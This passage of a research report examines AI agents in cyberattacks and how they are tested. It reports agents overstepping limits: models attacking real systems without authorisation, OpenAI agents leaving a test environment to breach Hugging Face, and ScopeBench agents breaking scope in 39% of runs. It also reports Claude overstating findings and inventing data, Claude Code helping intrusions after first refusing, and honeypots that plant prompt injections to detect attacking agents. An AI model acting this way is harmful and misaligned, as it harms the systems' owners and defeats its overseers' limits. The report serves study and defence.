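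Such incidents were rare. Anthropic found the first three, which comprised six runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts. A later search of about 481 million found no further cases as severe. The incidents were probably rare more because the circumstances seldom arose than because of how the models responded to them. Anthropic says it had never deliberately tested a model on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted area. When it built a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in about 30% of runs. That figure is hard to interpret because they always stated first that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

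Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. Truffle's experiment weakens that view, because its agents used Anthropic's commercial service and had only been asked for an article. But their actions were much less severe, and the models were older.

Two other incidents from mid-2026 also came out of testing by developers or governments. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this case from the three the company had reported in July, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In July, OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI confirmed its role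 five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

### Whether agents keep to stated limits

None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeBench*, tested how much difference stating the scope makes. They built 30 web-security tasks in which the agent could reach the goal only by breaking the rules. Eight models attempted each task three times under each of three sets of instructions: no limits, limits in a short casual message, and the same limits in a formal brief. This produced 2,160 runs, 1,440 of them with limits.

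In one task, the agent had an ordinary user's login to a helpdesk and had to check whether that user could read a restricted ticket. The agent was allowed to request the ticket but not to change its owner. It could read the ticket only by first assigning the ticket to itself, so the correct response was to report that it could not read the ticket by permitted means.

If an agent retrieved the hidden text and submitted it despite the limits, it must have broken them. For the other runs, a second model read the record and judged whether any action had gone out of scope. If *m* is the share of runs with a submitted answer, and *q* is the share of the remaining runs that the judge flagged, the estimated violation rate is

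*m* + (1 − *m*)*q*

For Claude Opus 4.8, *m* was 9.4% and *q* was 22.7%, so the model violated its scope in 30% of runs.

| Model | Solved with no limits | Solved by breaking limits | Stayed in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 9% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 32% | 34% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 68% | 23% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 19% | 55% |
| GLM 5.2 | 54% | 13% | 65% |
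| GPT-5.4 mini | 44% | 20% | 61% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12% | 4% | 87% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12% | 4% | 76% |

The limits clearly had an effect, since Opus 4.8 solved 81% of the tasks without them and 9% with them. But across all models, agents broke the limits in 558 of the 1,440 runs (39%). More capable models did not consistently break them more often. Opus 4.8 solved more tasks than Sonnet 4.6 without limits, yet stayed within the limits about twice as often when they applied. The two weakest models appeared to comply well, but this may be partly because they seldom got far enough to have a chance to break the limits.

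In 46 runs, the agent obtained the hidden text by a prohibited action but did not submit it. Caldwell and colleagues often saw agents recognise that they had gone out of scope and spend their remaining turns looking for a permitted route. On a live system, the agent would by then already have read or changed something it shouldn't have.

Wording the limits casually or formally made no significant overall difference. Caldwell and colleagues conclude that owners should state the scope clearly but not rely on formal wording in place of technical barriers and monitoring.

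The 39% is probably too high for everyday testing. None of the tasks offered a permitted way to make progress, whereas a real tester usually has one. The judge also flagged too much. An expert checked 50 of its positive verdicts and found only 36 correct. Correcting for this raises Opus 4.8's rate of staying in scope from 70% to about 77%. The tasks also resembled hacking competitions, which may have made the agents either more careful or more willing to break rules.

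### Why agents go looking for flaws

The simplest explanation is pressure to complete the task. Truffle's agents met a broken page, Transluce's agents turned to attacks after ordinary retrieval failed, and ScopeBench's agents had no permitted way to finish. Being blocked therefore seems to be a common trigger, but none of these studies varied whether agents were blocked. A direct test would give agents the same flawed website, with the page working in half of the runs and broken in the other half, and compare how often they exploited the flaw.

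Pressure also cannot fully explain the probing, because blocked agents often do something else. Opus 4.8 stayed within ScopeBench's limits in most runs, and attacks were a tiny fraction of the requests that agents sent to the Department of Education's site. Opportunity also seems to matter. Truffle's error message practically pointed to the flaw, which may explain why exploitation was so common there.

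A second explanation is that the agents thought they were in an exercise and attacked targets they would otherwise have left alone. This fits the behaviour of the internal research model, which stopped when it concluded that its targets were real. But when Anthropic reran that model from earlier points, it continued the attack in most cases, so it may have stopped by chance. The explanation fits the other incidents less well, because Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, and Mythos 5 mostly carried on when Anthropic gave it clearer evidence that the setting was real.

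Agents may also misread what they have permission to do. Opus 4.7 assumed that the company was part of its exercise, and it attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An agent given an ordinary request could make a similar mistake by taking "find me this article" as permission to get the article by any means. If so, clearer instructions should reduce the problem. ScopeBench's results suggest that they do, but not enough to make an agent safe to run unsupervised.

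The third explanation is training. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that preceded a reward. If the grader checks only whether the final answer is correct, a run that found the answer through a security flaw gets the same reward as one that found it on a public page. Over many runs, the model could learn to keep trying any method that might work.

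Transluce's timeline is compatible with this. In November 2025, the agents may have used the scanning service only to look things up. By March 2026, they were finding ways around access limits, and by May they were attempting exploits. Cable and colleagues say that the agents may have learned this behaviour over one or more training runs, but that their data do not prove it. They are also less sure that the November requests came from the same agents. A newer model or harder questions could produce the same sequence without any learning from these tasks. The exploit attempts the researchers found all appear to have failed, so they would have earned no reward, although successful workarounds and breaches could have.

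Anthropic looked for a cause in its training and found no single one. Biased reasoning appeared in records from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the tasks were not directly rewarding it. More training aimed at good behaviour reduced it. These findings bear more on how models justify an action than on whether they learn to try it.

A blocked task is the best-supported trigger for this probing. Training that rewards completing tasks is a plausible but unproven reason why agents keep going when they should stop. Transluce's researchers couldn't test this explanation for the agents they tracked because they had only the agents' requests, and the test would require OpenAI's records of the agents' reasoning and of which runs earned a reward.

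## What is known of attackers' use of such agents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group in its November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

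### What Claude did in the espionage campaign

People chose the targets. Claude then mapped each target's systems, looked for flaws and tested whether they were exploitable. In one example, it found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf, and confirmed it before a person approved the attack. Once inside a network, Claude collected login details, tried them on other internal systems, searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value. People made the final decision on which data to take.

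Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It cites the pace, which peaked at several operations a second, far faster than a person could type. The pace alone shows that software was sending the commands, but not that the model was choosing them, because a conventional scanner is just as fast. The sessions would be better evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published any of them.

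In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In another, extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. The operator's share of the time was roughly 3–5% in these examples. Anthropic puts people's share of the whole campaign higher, at 10–20%, perhaps because choosing targets and setting up each operation also took time.

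Claude also "frequently overstated findings" and occasionally made up data. For instance, it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, or presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Outside doubts about the account

Independent researchers were sceptical. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, a summary of their objections, reports that some had found that agents could not complete long tasks without human input and were little better than hacking tools in use for decades. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". Others noted that only a few of about 30 attacks had worked.

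The objection about long tasks is now weaker. By April 2026, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, two models could complete all 32 steps of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack, though the network was small and weakly defended. This makes Anthropic's account easier to believe, though it doesn't prove that an older Claude model did most of the work in September 2025. The low success rate is also compatible with Anthropic's account, since an agent can work independently and still usually fail.

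The lack of published evidence is a more serious problem. Anthropic did not name the victims or explain how it had linked the group to China. It also published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations could have looked for in their own records.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells Claude for cyber defence and recommends such uses in the same report. But a company has little reason to invent a failure of its own safeguards, so Anthropic's claim that the misuse occurred is more credible than its claim that the misuse was unprecedented.

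### Records from attackers' own servers

Some of the 2026 evidence is better because researchers recovered files from machines that attackers controlled. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes how one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The breach affected tax records, patient files and electoral systems, among other things. Claude Code initially refused but then helped with the intrusions, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen data.

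The recovered records contain 1,088 prompts from the operator and 5,317 commands that the AI executed over 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt and 32 prompts per session. The agent therefore did much more than give advice, but the operator still directed it closely. No other public case shows so directly how the operator and the agent divided the work.

The Bissa platform reached many more victims, though AI played a smaller part. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an exposed server containing more than 13,000 files. The scanner searched for websites with React2Shell, a publicly known flaw affecting sites built with the Next.js framework, and stole passwords and other secrets from them. Its logs recorded more than 900 successful exploits among millions of targets, or fewer than one in 2,000 if there were at least two million targets.

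Transcripts on the server show the operator using Claude Code to understand the scanner's code, work out why it was missing targets and plan improvements. The scanner itself exploited the known flaw, using a prepared module. Check Point Research places the AI "one step back from the exploitation layer", yet in its conclusions it cites Bissa as an example of AI operating as part of an attack. Bissa is better evidence that a coding agent can help someone build and run a conventional scanner.

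The DFIR Report highlights three victims whose compromised data included much more than passwords. For two of them, the researchers could not determine how the attacker got in.

In a third case, an agent exposed its operator by starting a file server that made its home directory public. This led Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, to find the agent. It ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek, listed possible vulnerabilities, downloaded publicly available exploit code and tried it on targets. According to the security company Deepwatch, the autonomous attacks initially stalled at login barriers. The attacker then took over by hand, using information the agent had gathered, and stole data. Reports of agents failing are rare, so this one helps balance the reports of success.

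### Google's zero-day and exploit_agent

In April 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet widespread. In May, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) described attackers' use of AI as reaching an industrial scale. The report draws on Google's incident response work, activity on its Gemini models and the group's own research.

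That report included a zero-day exploit, which is working code that exploits a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) reports that the flaw was in a popular web-based tool for administering computer systems. It let someone with a valid password skip the second login check, because a developer had coded an assumption that contradicted the tool's own login rules. Google told the maker before the criminals could carry out a planned mass attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the criminals' errors would probably have interfered with the attack.

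Google had high confidence that an AI model helped both find the flaw and write the exploit. It cited signs in the script such as an invented severity score and textbook formatting. These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but much weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the script.

The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a framework that the analysts named exploit_agent. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the framework monitors widely used software for security patches, uses several agents to infer what each patch fixed, and then writes an exploit and runs it. Application Security Standards' *Google Finds AI Exploit Framework, Urges Faster Security Response* adds that Google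 found the framework on an exposed server. Victim data on the server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

Google believes this was the first cyberattack in which no person took part at any stage of the intrusion. Code on a server can show what a system was designed to do, but only complete logs of real attacks could confirm that nobody intervened. Otto does not say how many sites the framework broke into. Google inferred from comments in the code that the hackers spoke Russian, but it did not name a group or a state.

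The framework also had an easier task than CodeWall's agent had at McKinsey. A patch shows roughly where a flaw was, much as the public descriptions did in Fang's 2024 experiment. This means exploit_agent does not have to discover an unknown flaw, but it does have to reach sites that have not yet installed the patch.

### Counting agents with decoy servers

A decoy server, or honeypot, looks vulnerable but has no legitimate users, so anyone who tries to break in is probably an attacker. It also records ordinary attacks, which a threat report does not, so researchers can estimate what share of all attacks involve agents.

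Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, ran decoys on ten internet addresses for about three months. The decoys imitated SSH, a service for controlling a computer remotely with text commands. The researchers placed prompt injections in the login message and command replies, asking the visitor to do something unrelated to the attack. A language model might follow such a request, which a conventional script would ignore.

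A curious person might also follow the instruction, so the researchers timed the responses too. Their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person can read the request and type an answer. Scripts are also fast, so a visitor had to both follow the instruction and reply quickly to pass the full test.

The decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight came from potential agents, about one in a million. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16.6 million interactions and 14 potential agents. Three of the 14 had also passed the timing test. The 14 detections came from seven addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

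These figures are probably too low, because an agent that ignores the planted instruction looks like a script, and newer models are better at ignoring such instructions. But even if only one agent in a hundred had followed them, the first eight detections would imply about 800 agents, or one in 10,000 attempts, so agents were almost certainly a very small share of the traffic to these decoys. Their share of the harm could be much larger, since a script can guess thousands of passwords without getting in.

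The counts also predate the 2026 cases and do not cover web applications. daily.dev's *Catching AI Red Teamers in the Wild*, a short second-hand summary, describes a web decoy that recorded one suspected agent making 58 requests in 19 minutes. The visitor switched between tools, picked out fake login details from comments in the page's code and changed its approach. The combination suggests an agent, although someone could program a script to do any one of these things. One visitor is too few to estimate how common such agents are.

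Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found prompt injection unreliable against leading models, and in *Say Shibboleth* they have since tried a method that does not depend on it. Their decoys hand over fake credentials only after the visitor writes a short text, such as a record of a planned change. An agent will usually write one to get the credentials, and the wording helps to show which model it uses. In laboratory tests, the method identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. The wording still gave useful clues when the researchers told agents to hide their identity.

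The researchers ran these agents themselves, so the results don't show how common agents are among real attackers. Some agents may also avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an agent recognised open-source decoys 97% of the time when its instructions listed signs to look for, and 19% of the time without the list.

In May 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues wrote that policymakers still lacked an empirical basis for assessing the threat from such agents. They recommended that organisations already running decoys start collecting data on the agents.

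### Familiar flaws, more speed and scale

Attackers' agents have mostly used the same kinds of weakness that testers' agents find. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* examines seven incidents, including a campaign in Taiwan in which attackers took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. Tenable identifies weak passwords and badly configured login systems as the common way in, although one of the attackers exploited a published flaw in a tool for building AI workflows. (Tenable sells a product that looks for such login problems.)

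| Weakness | In attacks | In tests and research |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or exposed login details | Tenable's incidents | Default passwords in the ARTEMIS trial; Bain's public web code |
| Published flaws in common software | Bissa; exploit_agent; the DeepSeek agent | CVE-Bench |
| Unknown flaws in common software | The zero-day that Google reported in May | The WordPress flaws that Otto and Kues found |
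| Unknown flaws in one organisation's own application | Possibly the example in Anthropic's account | McKinsey's Lilli |

Attackers' use of these agents differs from testers' mainly in emphasis. An attacker who will accept any victim does best with a published flaw in common software, because one exploit works on many sites, while a tester has to examine one client's application, including the parts that exist nowhere else. Underreporting could also help explain the lack of a clear attack resembling the Lilli case, since a company that loses data through a flaw in its own software has little reason to publish the details.

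None of these operations depended on a new type of flaw. Check Point Research concludes that the techniques "aren't new", and that AI has changed the speed, scale and breadth of knowledge available to an attacker. The Mexican case supports the claim about scale, because one person attacked nine agencies in under two months. The most novel element is that exploit_agent automates every step from reading a patch to attacking a website, but each step is familiar.

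The evidence about speed is less direct. Check Point cites a flaw in LMDeploy, software for running AI models, that attackers exploited within 12 hours of its announcement, although no exploit was public. The attackers may have used AI, but a skilled person could have written an exploit in that time without it.

Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of a 21 October patch for two flaws in the programming language PHP. Most did not work and were probably AI-generated, so attackers seem to face a problem similar to the false reports that burden software maintainers. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may have contributed to the rise, but the count includes zero-days that people found, and better detection would also increase it.

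Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) tries to assess how much AI added to each operation's speed, scale and depth. Anthropic argues that the risk comes more from using AI throughout an operation than from using it to write exploits. According to The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026), several of these operations used multiple agents to find and exploit targets and steal data, while people mainly chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The division of labour was similar in the 2025 campaign, which suggests that it was not unique to that campaign.

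### The limits of threat reports

| Operation | Seen directly | Inferred | Interest of those reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 espionage campaign | Activity on Anthropic's service | State sponsorship; Claude's share of the work | Anthropic sells Claude for cyber defence |
| Mexican agencies | Prompts and commands from the operator's servers | A financial motive | Check Point sells security products |
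| Bissa | Files, logs and Claude transcripts | How the operator chose which victims to pursue | Two of the researchers work for companies that sell security products |
| May zero-day | The exploit script | AI's part in finding the flaw | Google sells AI models and security services |
| exploit_agent | Code and victims' data | Russian-speaking authors; no human involvement | As above |
| DeepSeek agent | Session logs and configuration files | How far its scouting helped the later manual attacks | Palo Alto Networks and Deepwatch sell security services |

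The companies' reports can be true despite their interests, and readers need to take less on trust in the cases where files were recovered. The Bissa researchers base their most important claims on the operator's own logs. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* identifies the researchers as Zach Stanford of Microsoft and Renzon Cruz of Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic has also become more open. Its September report includes indicators of compromise that outsiders can check, as Maier (2026) notes in *AI in the Crosshairs*.

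How these cases came to light is a bigger source of bias. Check Point Research says that every operation in its digest became known through an attacker's mistake or an AI company's monitoring, and none through the victims' defences. Exposed servers revealed Bissa, exploit_agent and the DeepSeek agent. The record therefore overrepresents attackers who are careless or who use commercial AI services. A careful group that ran an open-weight model on its own hardware would probably not appear in it.

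The public record may also lag behind what the best models can do. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable it found, not typical misuse. Only one involved a Fable or Mythos model, and that was an attempt to copy the model's abilities, not a cyberattack.

Most threat reports also omit failed attempts, as CodeWall's posts do. Anthropic's account of a handful of successes among about 30 targets and the log of Bissa's 900 exploits among millions of sites are partial exceptions. These two rates come from very different kinds of attack, and neither shows how likely an agent is to break into a particular company's application.

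## Whether the shared capability favours attackers or defenders

Better agents help both attackers and defenders. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as they have a working exploit, but a defender gains nothing from finding the flaw until someone fixes it. Which side benefits more therefore depends largely on how often both find the same flaws and how long fixes take.

### When finding a flaw does good

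Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) questioned whether searching for flaws was worth the effort. The usual argument for doing so is that every flaw a well-meaning researcher finds leaves one fewer for criminals. Rescorla pointed out that publishing a flaw also does harm, even with a fix, because all attackers learn of it at once and many users take months to install the fix. If the researcher had kept quiet, perhaps nobody else would ever have found the flaw.

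Let *C*pub be the cost of attacks after a flaw becomes public, *C*priv the cost of attacks while only a few attackers know of it, and *p* the chance that an attacker finds it if the researcher says nothing. Disclosure then lowers the expected cost only if

*p*(*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

If secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as public ones, *p* has to be above 80%. To estimate *p*, Rescorla took 1,391 flaws from a US government database and looked for signs that programs were running out of them. If they were, somebody would probably find any given flaw eventually. On assumptions that favoured disclosure, half of the flaws would be found in about 2.5 years. But the data were also consistent with a supply that was hardly shrinking, in which case *p* would be tiny. Rescorla found only weak evidence that the effort was well spent, and warned that the data were of poor quality.

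Rescorla's argument assumes that secret attacks stay small. Tödtmann (2004), in a reply also titled *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, objected that this leaves out large-scale automated attacks, such as worms that spread without anyone directing them. Agents strengthen this objection because they let a small group use a secret flaw against many targets. Rescorla would presumably answer that someone soon notices attacks on that scale, and the flaw is then no longer secret.

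The argument also applies much less to a web application that one organisation runs for itself. Once McKinsey had repaired Lilli, publication gave attackers nothing to use against it, because no customers still had to install a fix. *C*pub was close to zero, so the inequality holds for almost any *p*. Rescorla acknowledged in a footnote that finding flaws may be worthwhile where the owner can fix them without disclosing them.

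### How often two parties find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 measured rediscovery more directly. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, analysed a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying flaws. The figure was under 1% for a 90-day period and 40% for all 14 years. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years before its flaw became public.

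Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked at more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the cryptographic library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two separate parties had reported it, which in practice had to happen before it became public. The overall rate was 12.7%. It was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android, while OpenSSL had only two duplicates among 57 flaws. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. (An earlier version of the study gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it had counted duplicates that Google's own testing software generated.)

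The two studies covered different kinds of searcher. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build exploits for private use look for different flaws, and use different techniques, than people who plan to report what they find. Herr and colleagues studied people who were all examining the same popular programs, sometimes with the same tools. Neither group of researchers could observe the flaws that attackers find and keep secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND figure, which measures how often flaws become public, not how often a rival finds them in secret.

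Agents have probably pushed rediscovery well above these levels. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, says that the kernel's security list received five to ten reports a day in early 2026, most of them correct, up from two or three a week about two years earlier (quoted in Willison, 2026). He adds that the list had also begun to receive daily duplicates, which had "never happened before". According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, the kernel's documentation now states that several researchers tend to find the same AI-detected flaws at once, often on the same day. Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, calls such flaws "pretty much by definition not secret" in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*.

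These duplicates come from people who report flaws. Attackers who run similar models probably find many of the same flaws, but nobody has counted how many. If they do find many of them, Rescorla's *p* is now much higher than it was in 2004, and keeping quiet about a flaw is a worse option than it was then.

### When both sides search harder

Theorists of conflict have modelled what happens when both sides get better at finding flaws. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and attackers and defenders each find *n* of them at random. Attackers can use the ones that defenders missed, which on average number

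*n*(1 − *n*/*N*)

If there are 100 flaws, attackers have 9 that defenders have missed when each side finds 10, 25 when each finds 50, and 9 when each finds 90. Better tools therefore help attackers at first, when the two sides seldom find the same flaws, and help defenders later, when they miss very few. Overlap of the kind seen in the kernel reports also helps defenders in this model, because they find more of the flaws that attackers would have used.

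But in the model, a flaw is harmless once defenders have found it. Suppose instead that they repair only a share *r* of their finds in time. Attackers are then left with *n*(1 − *rn*/*N*) usable flaws. If *r* is 25%, they have about 10 when each side finds 10, 44 when each finds 50, and 70 when each finds 90. A turning point in the number of usable flaws exists only if *r* is above one half. Below that share, better tools on both sides keep helping attackers, however good the tools become.

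### A race between finding and fixing

A second model, which is only an illustration, brings in time. Attackers find a particular flaw at a constant rate of *a* per month, defenders find it independently at a rate of *b*, and a repair takes *d* months. Defenders find the flaw first with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*). Attackers then fail to find it during the repair with probability e^(−*ad*). The chance that defenders fix the flaw before an attacker finds it is therefore

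*b*/(*a* + *b*) × e^(−*ad*)

| Situation | *a* and *b*, per month | Repair time | Fixed before an attacker finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow search | 0.1 | One month | 45% |
| Both sides ten times faster | 1 | One month | 18% |
| Faster search, quick repair | 1 | One day | 48% |
| Faster search, two months of testing before release | 1 | One month | 89% |

In the last row, the owner tests the software for two months and delays the release until everything found is fixed. The owner has an 86% chance of finding the flaw in that time and, if they miss it, still has an 18% chance after release. At the slower rate, the same two months would raise the owner's chances only from 45% to 55%. Faster agents therefore help an owner who looks for flaws before release but hurt one who starts looking afterwards.

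Faster searching cannot make up for slow repairs. At the higher rate, if a repair took a month, even defenders who found the flaw at the moment of release would have only a 37% chance of fixing it in time.

These results depend on how fast attackers find flaws, and the rates in the table are invented. Ablon and Bogart's 5.7% a year corresponds to about 0.005 a month, a twentieth of the slower rate in the table. From that starting rate, a tenfold increase on both sides would lower the defenders' chances only from about 50% to 48%. An increase of that size is realistic for heavily studied software, since reports to the kernel list rose more than tenfold in about two years. The main unknown is the starting rate, which must vary enormously between Linux and a company's private expenses site.

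### How long repairs take

Most recent evidence on repair times is discouraging. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, or 14%. The company said that progress was now limited by checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than by finding them, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

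The backlog has since grown. On 22 May, Anthropic's public dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws of all severities, of which 97 were known to be fixed (archived on the security mailing list Openwall, 2026). By 2 November, it showed 5,087 reported and 629 fixed (Anthropic, 2026). The fixed share rose from 6% to 12%, but the number of flaws not known to be fixed tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three repairs a day.

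Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average probably covers only flaws that had already been patched, which would leave out the slow ones and make patching look faster than it is. The fixed share makes patching look slower than it is, because it includes flaws that maintainers have only just heard about and misses some that they fixed without an announcement.

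Outsiders have found the data hard to interpret. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the tiny number of patches "weird" and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an audit for the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic's list of individual flaws showed 202 fixes, while its dashboard showed 421. Garrity also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Part of the backlog may therefore be flaws that maintainers reasonably consider less urgent.

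After a developer publishes a fix, users still have to install it. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as already exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix had risen from 32 days to 43. Agents probably did not cause this, because the data predate the surge in AI-assisted discovery. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites Verizon's finding that the median organisation had about 50% more critical flaws to deal with than the year before. Qualys supplied over a billion repair records for Verizon's analysis, and in its article *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) writes that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind.

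If a fix takes two weeks to write and 43 days to install, 57 days in total, the model gives defenders a 41% chance at the slower rate of search and 7% at the faster one. By contrast, the three consultancies that CodeWall tested each closed their flaws within one or two days of being told. They controlled both the software and the servers, so one team could write and install the fix.

### Testing the model's assumptions

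Defenders have some advantages that the assumption of equal rates leaves out. They usually have the source code, which helped every model on AnonVul. They also have permission to test, so they can give an agent test accounts and let it work openly. If these advantages doubled the defenders' rate, their chance in the second row of the table would rise from 18% to 25%. This modest gain would be smaller for open-source software, because attackers can read the code too.

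The formula covers a single flaw, but an attacker may need only one of many. If an application has ten flaws and defenders have an 89% chance of fixing each in time, they have only a 31% chance of fixing all ten in time. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists needing only one flaw among the attacker's advantages, along with the freedom to choose the target and the moment. It adds that defenders need reliability and have more bureaucracy, both of which slow repairs. The 31% understates the defenders' chance of stopping an attack where one flaw does not give full access, or where monitoring catches the intrusion. An owner should therefore limit what any one flaw exposes.

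Some systems hardly ever receive fixes. RAND found in a separate report that mobile phones get minor updates every 20 days on average, and industrial control systems every 178. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if its product's maker no longer maintains the product. The repair time is infinite, so the defenders' chance in the model is zero. Unless the owner replaces or isolates such a system, better tools for finding flaws in it can only help attackers.

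A fix can also reveal the flaw. Rescorla mentioned persistent rumours that attackers studied patches to find the flaws they fixed, and exploit_agent automates the process. The attackers' rate therefore jumps on the day a patch comes out, just as users begin to install it. In Ablon and Bogart's collection, people needed a median of 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. At that speed, an attacker who started on the day of the patch would have had about three weeks to use the exploit before the median organisation finished its 43-day repair. Agents that write exploits in hours give attackers almost the full 43 days.

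The two sides' discoveries are also correlated in time. If a new model leads several researchers to the same kernel flaw on the same day, an attacker with that model may find it that day too. Defenders then get no head start, and the flaw is exposed for as long as the repair takes. So although defenders benefit when both sides find the same flaws, simultaneous discovery favours attackers unless repairs are fast.

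### The best case for each side

Optimists can point to owners who have already sped up both steps. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic also says that in the three weeks after it launched a code-scanning tool, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day, compared with about three a day in the open-source projects on its dashboard. Anthropic sells the tool, and the two counts cover different kinds of flaw and different numbers of people. But it convincingly explains that companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

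On this view, the current problem comes from old flaws that nobody had the means to find. Owners will gradually fix them, and agents will catch most new flaws before release (the last row of the table). Anthropic expects this in the long run, but says the period until then, when flaws are found quickly and patched slowly, brings new risks.

Pessimists doubt that the period will end soon. Developers keep adding code, which brings new flaws. The Snowflake flaw that GitHub's scan missed, for example, was only five days old. Rescorla found no clear sign that people were depleting the supply of flaws two decades ago. Attackers also do much of their damage with flaws that are already published, so what matters there is whether organisations install the fixes. Installation was getting slower before agents added to the workload. According to SecurityWeek, Verizon's 2025 report similarly showed that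 organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws studied in devices at the edge of their networks, despite working hard on them.

For software that many organisations install, the pessimists currently have the better evidence. Finding flaws has sped up far more than fixing them, and maintainers have fixed well under half of the reported flaws, the share above which the first model favours defenders. The fixed share is only a rough proxy for *r*, since many unfixed flaws are recent and attackers may never find them, but the gap is wide.

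The optimists' case is much stronger for a web application that its owner both writes and runs, because the owner can test it before release and fix flaws within a day, without giving attackers a patch to study. Owners who neither test before release nor fix flaws quickly still face attackers with faster tools.

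## Protecting the prompts and tools around a deployed model

An owner cannot count on fixing every flaw before an attacker finds it, so the damage a single flaw allows also matters. A flaw in an AI assistant's database can let an intruder change what the assistant tells its users.

### What an intruder could do with a stored prompt

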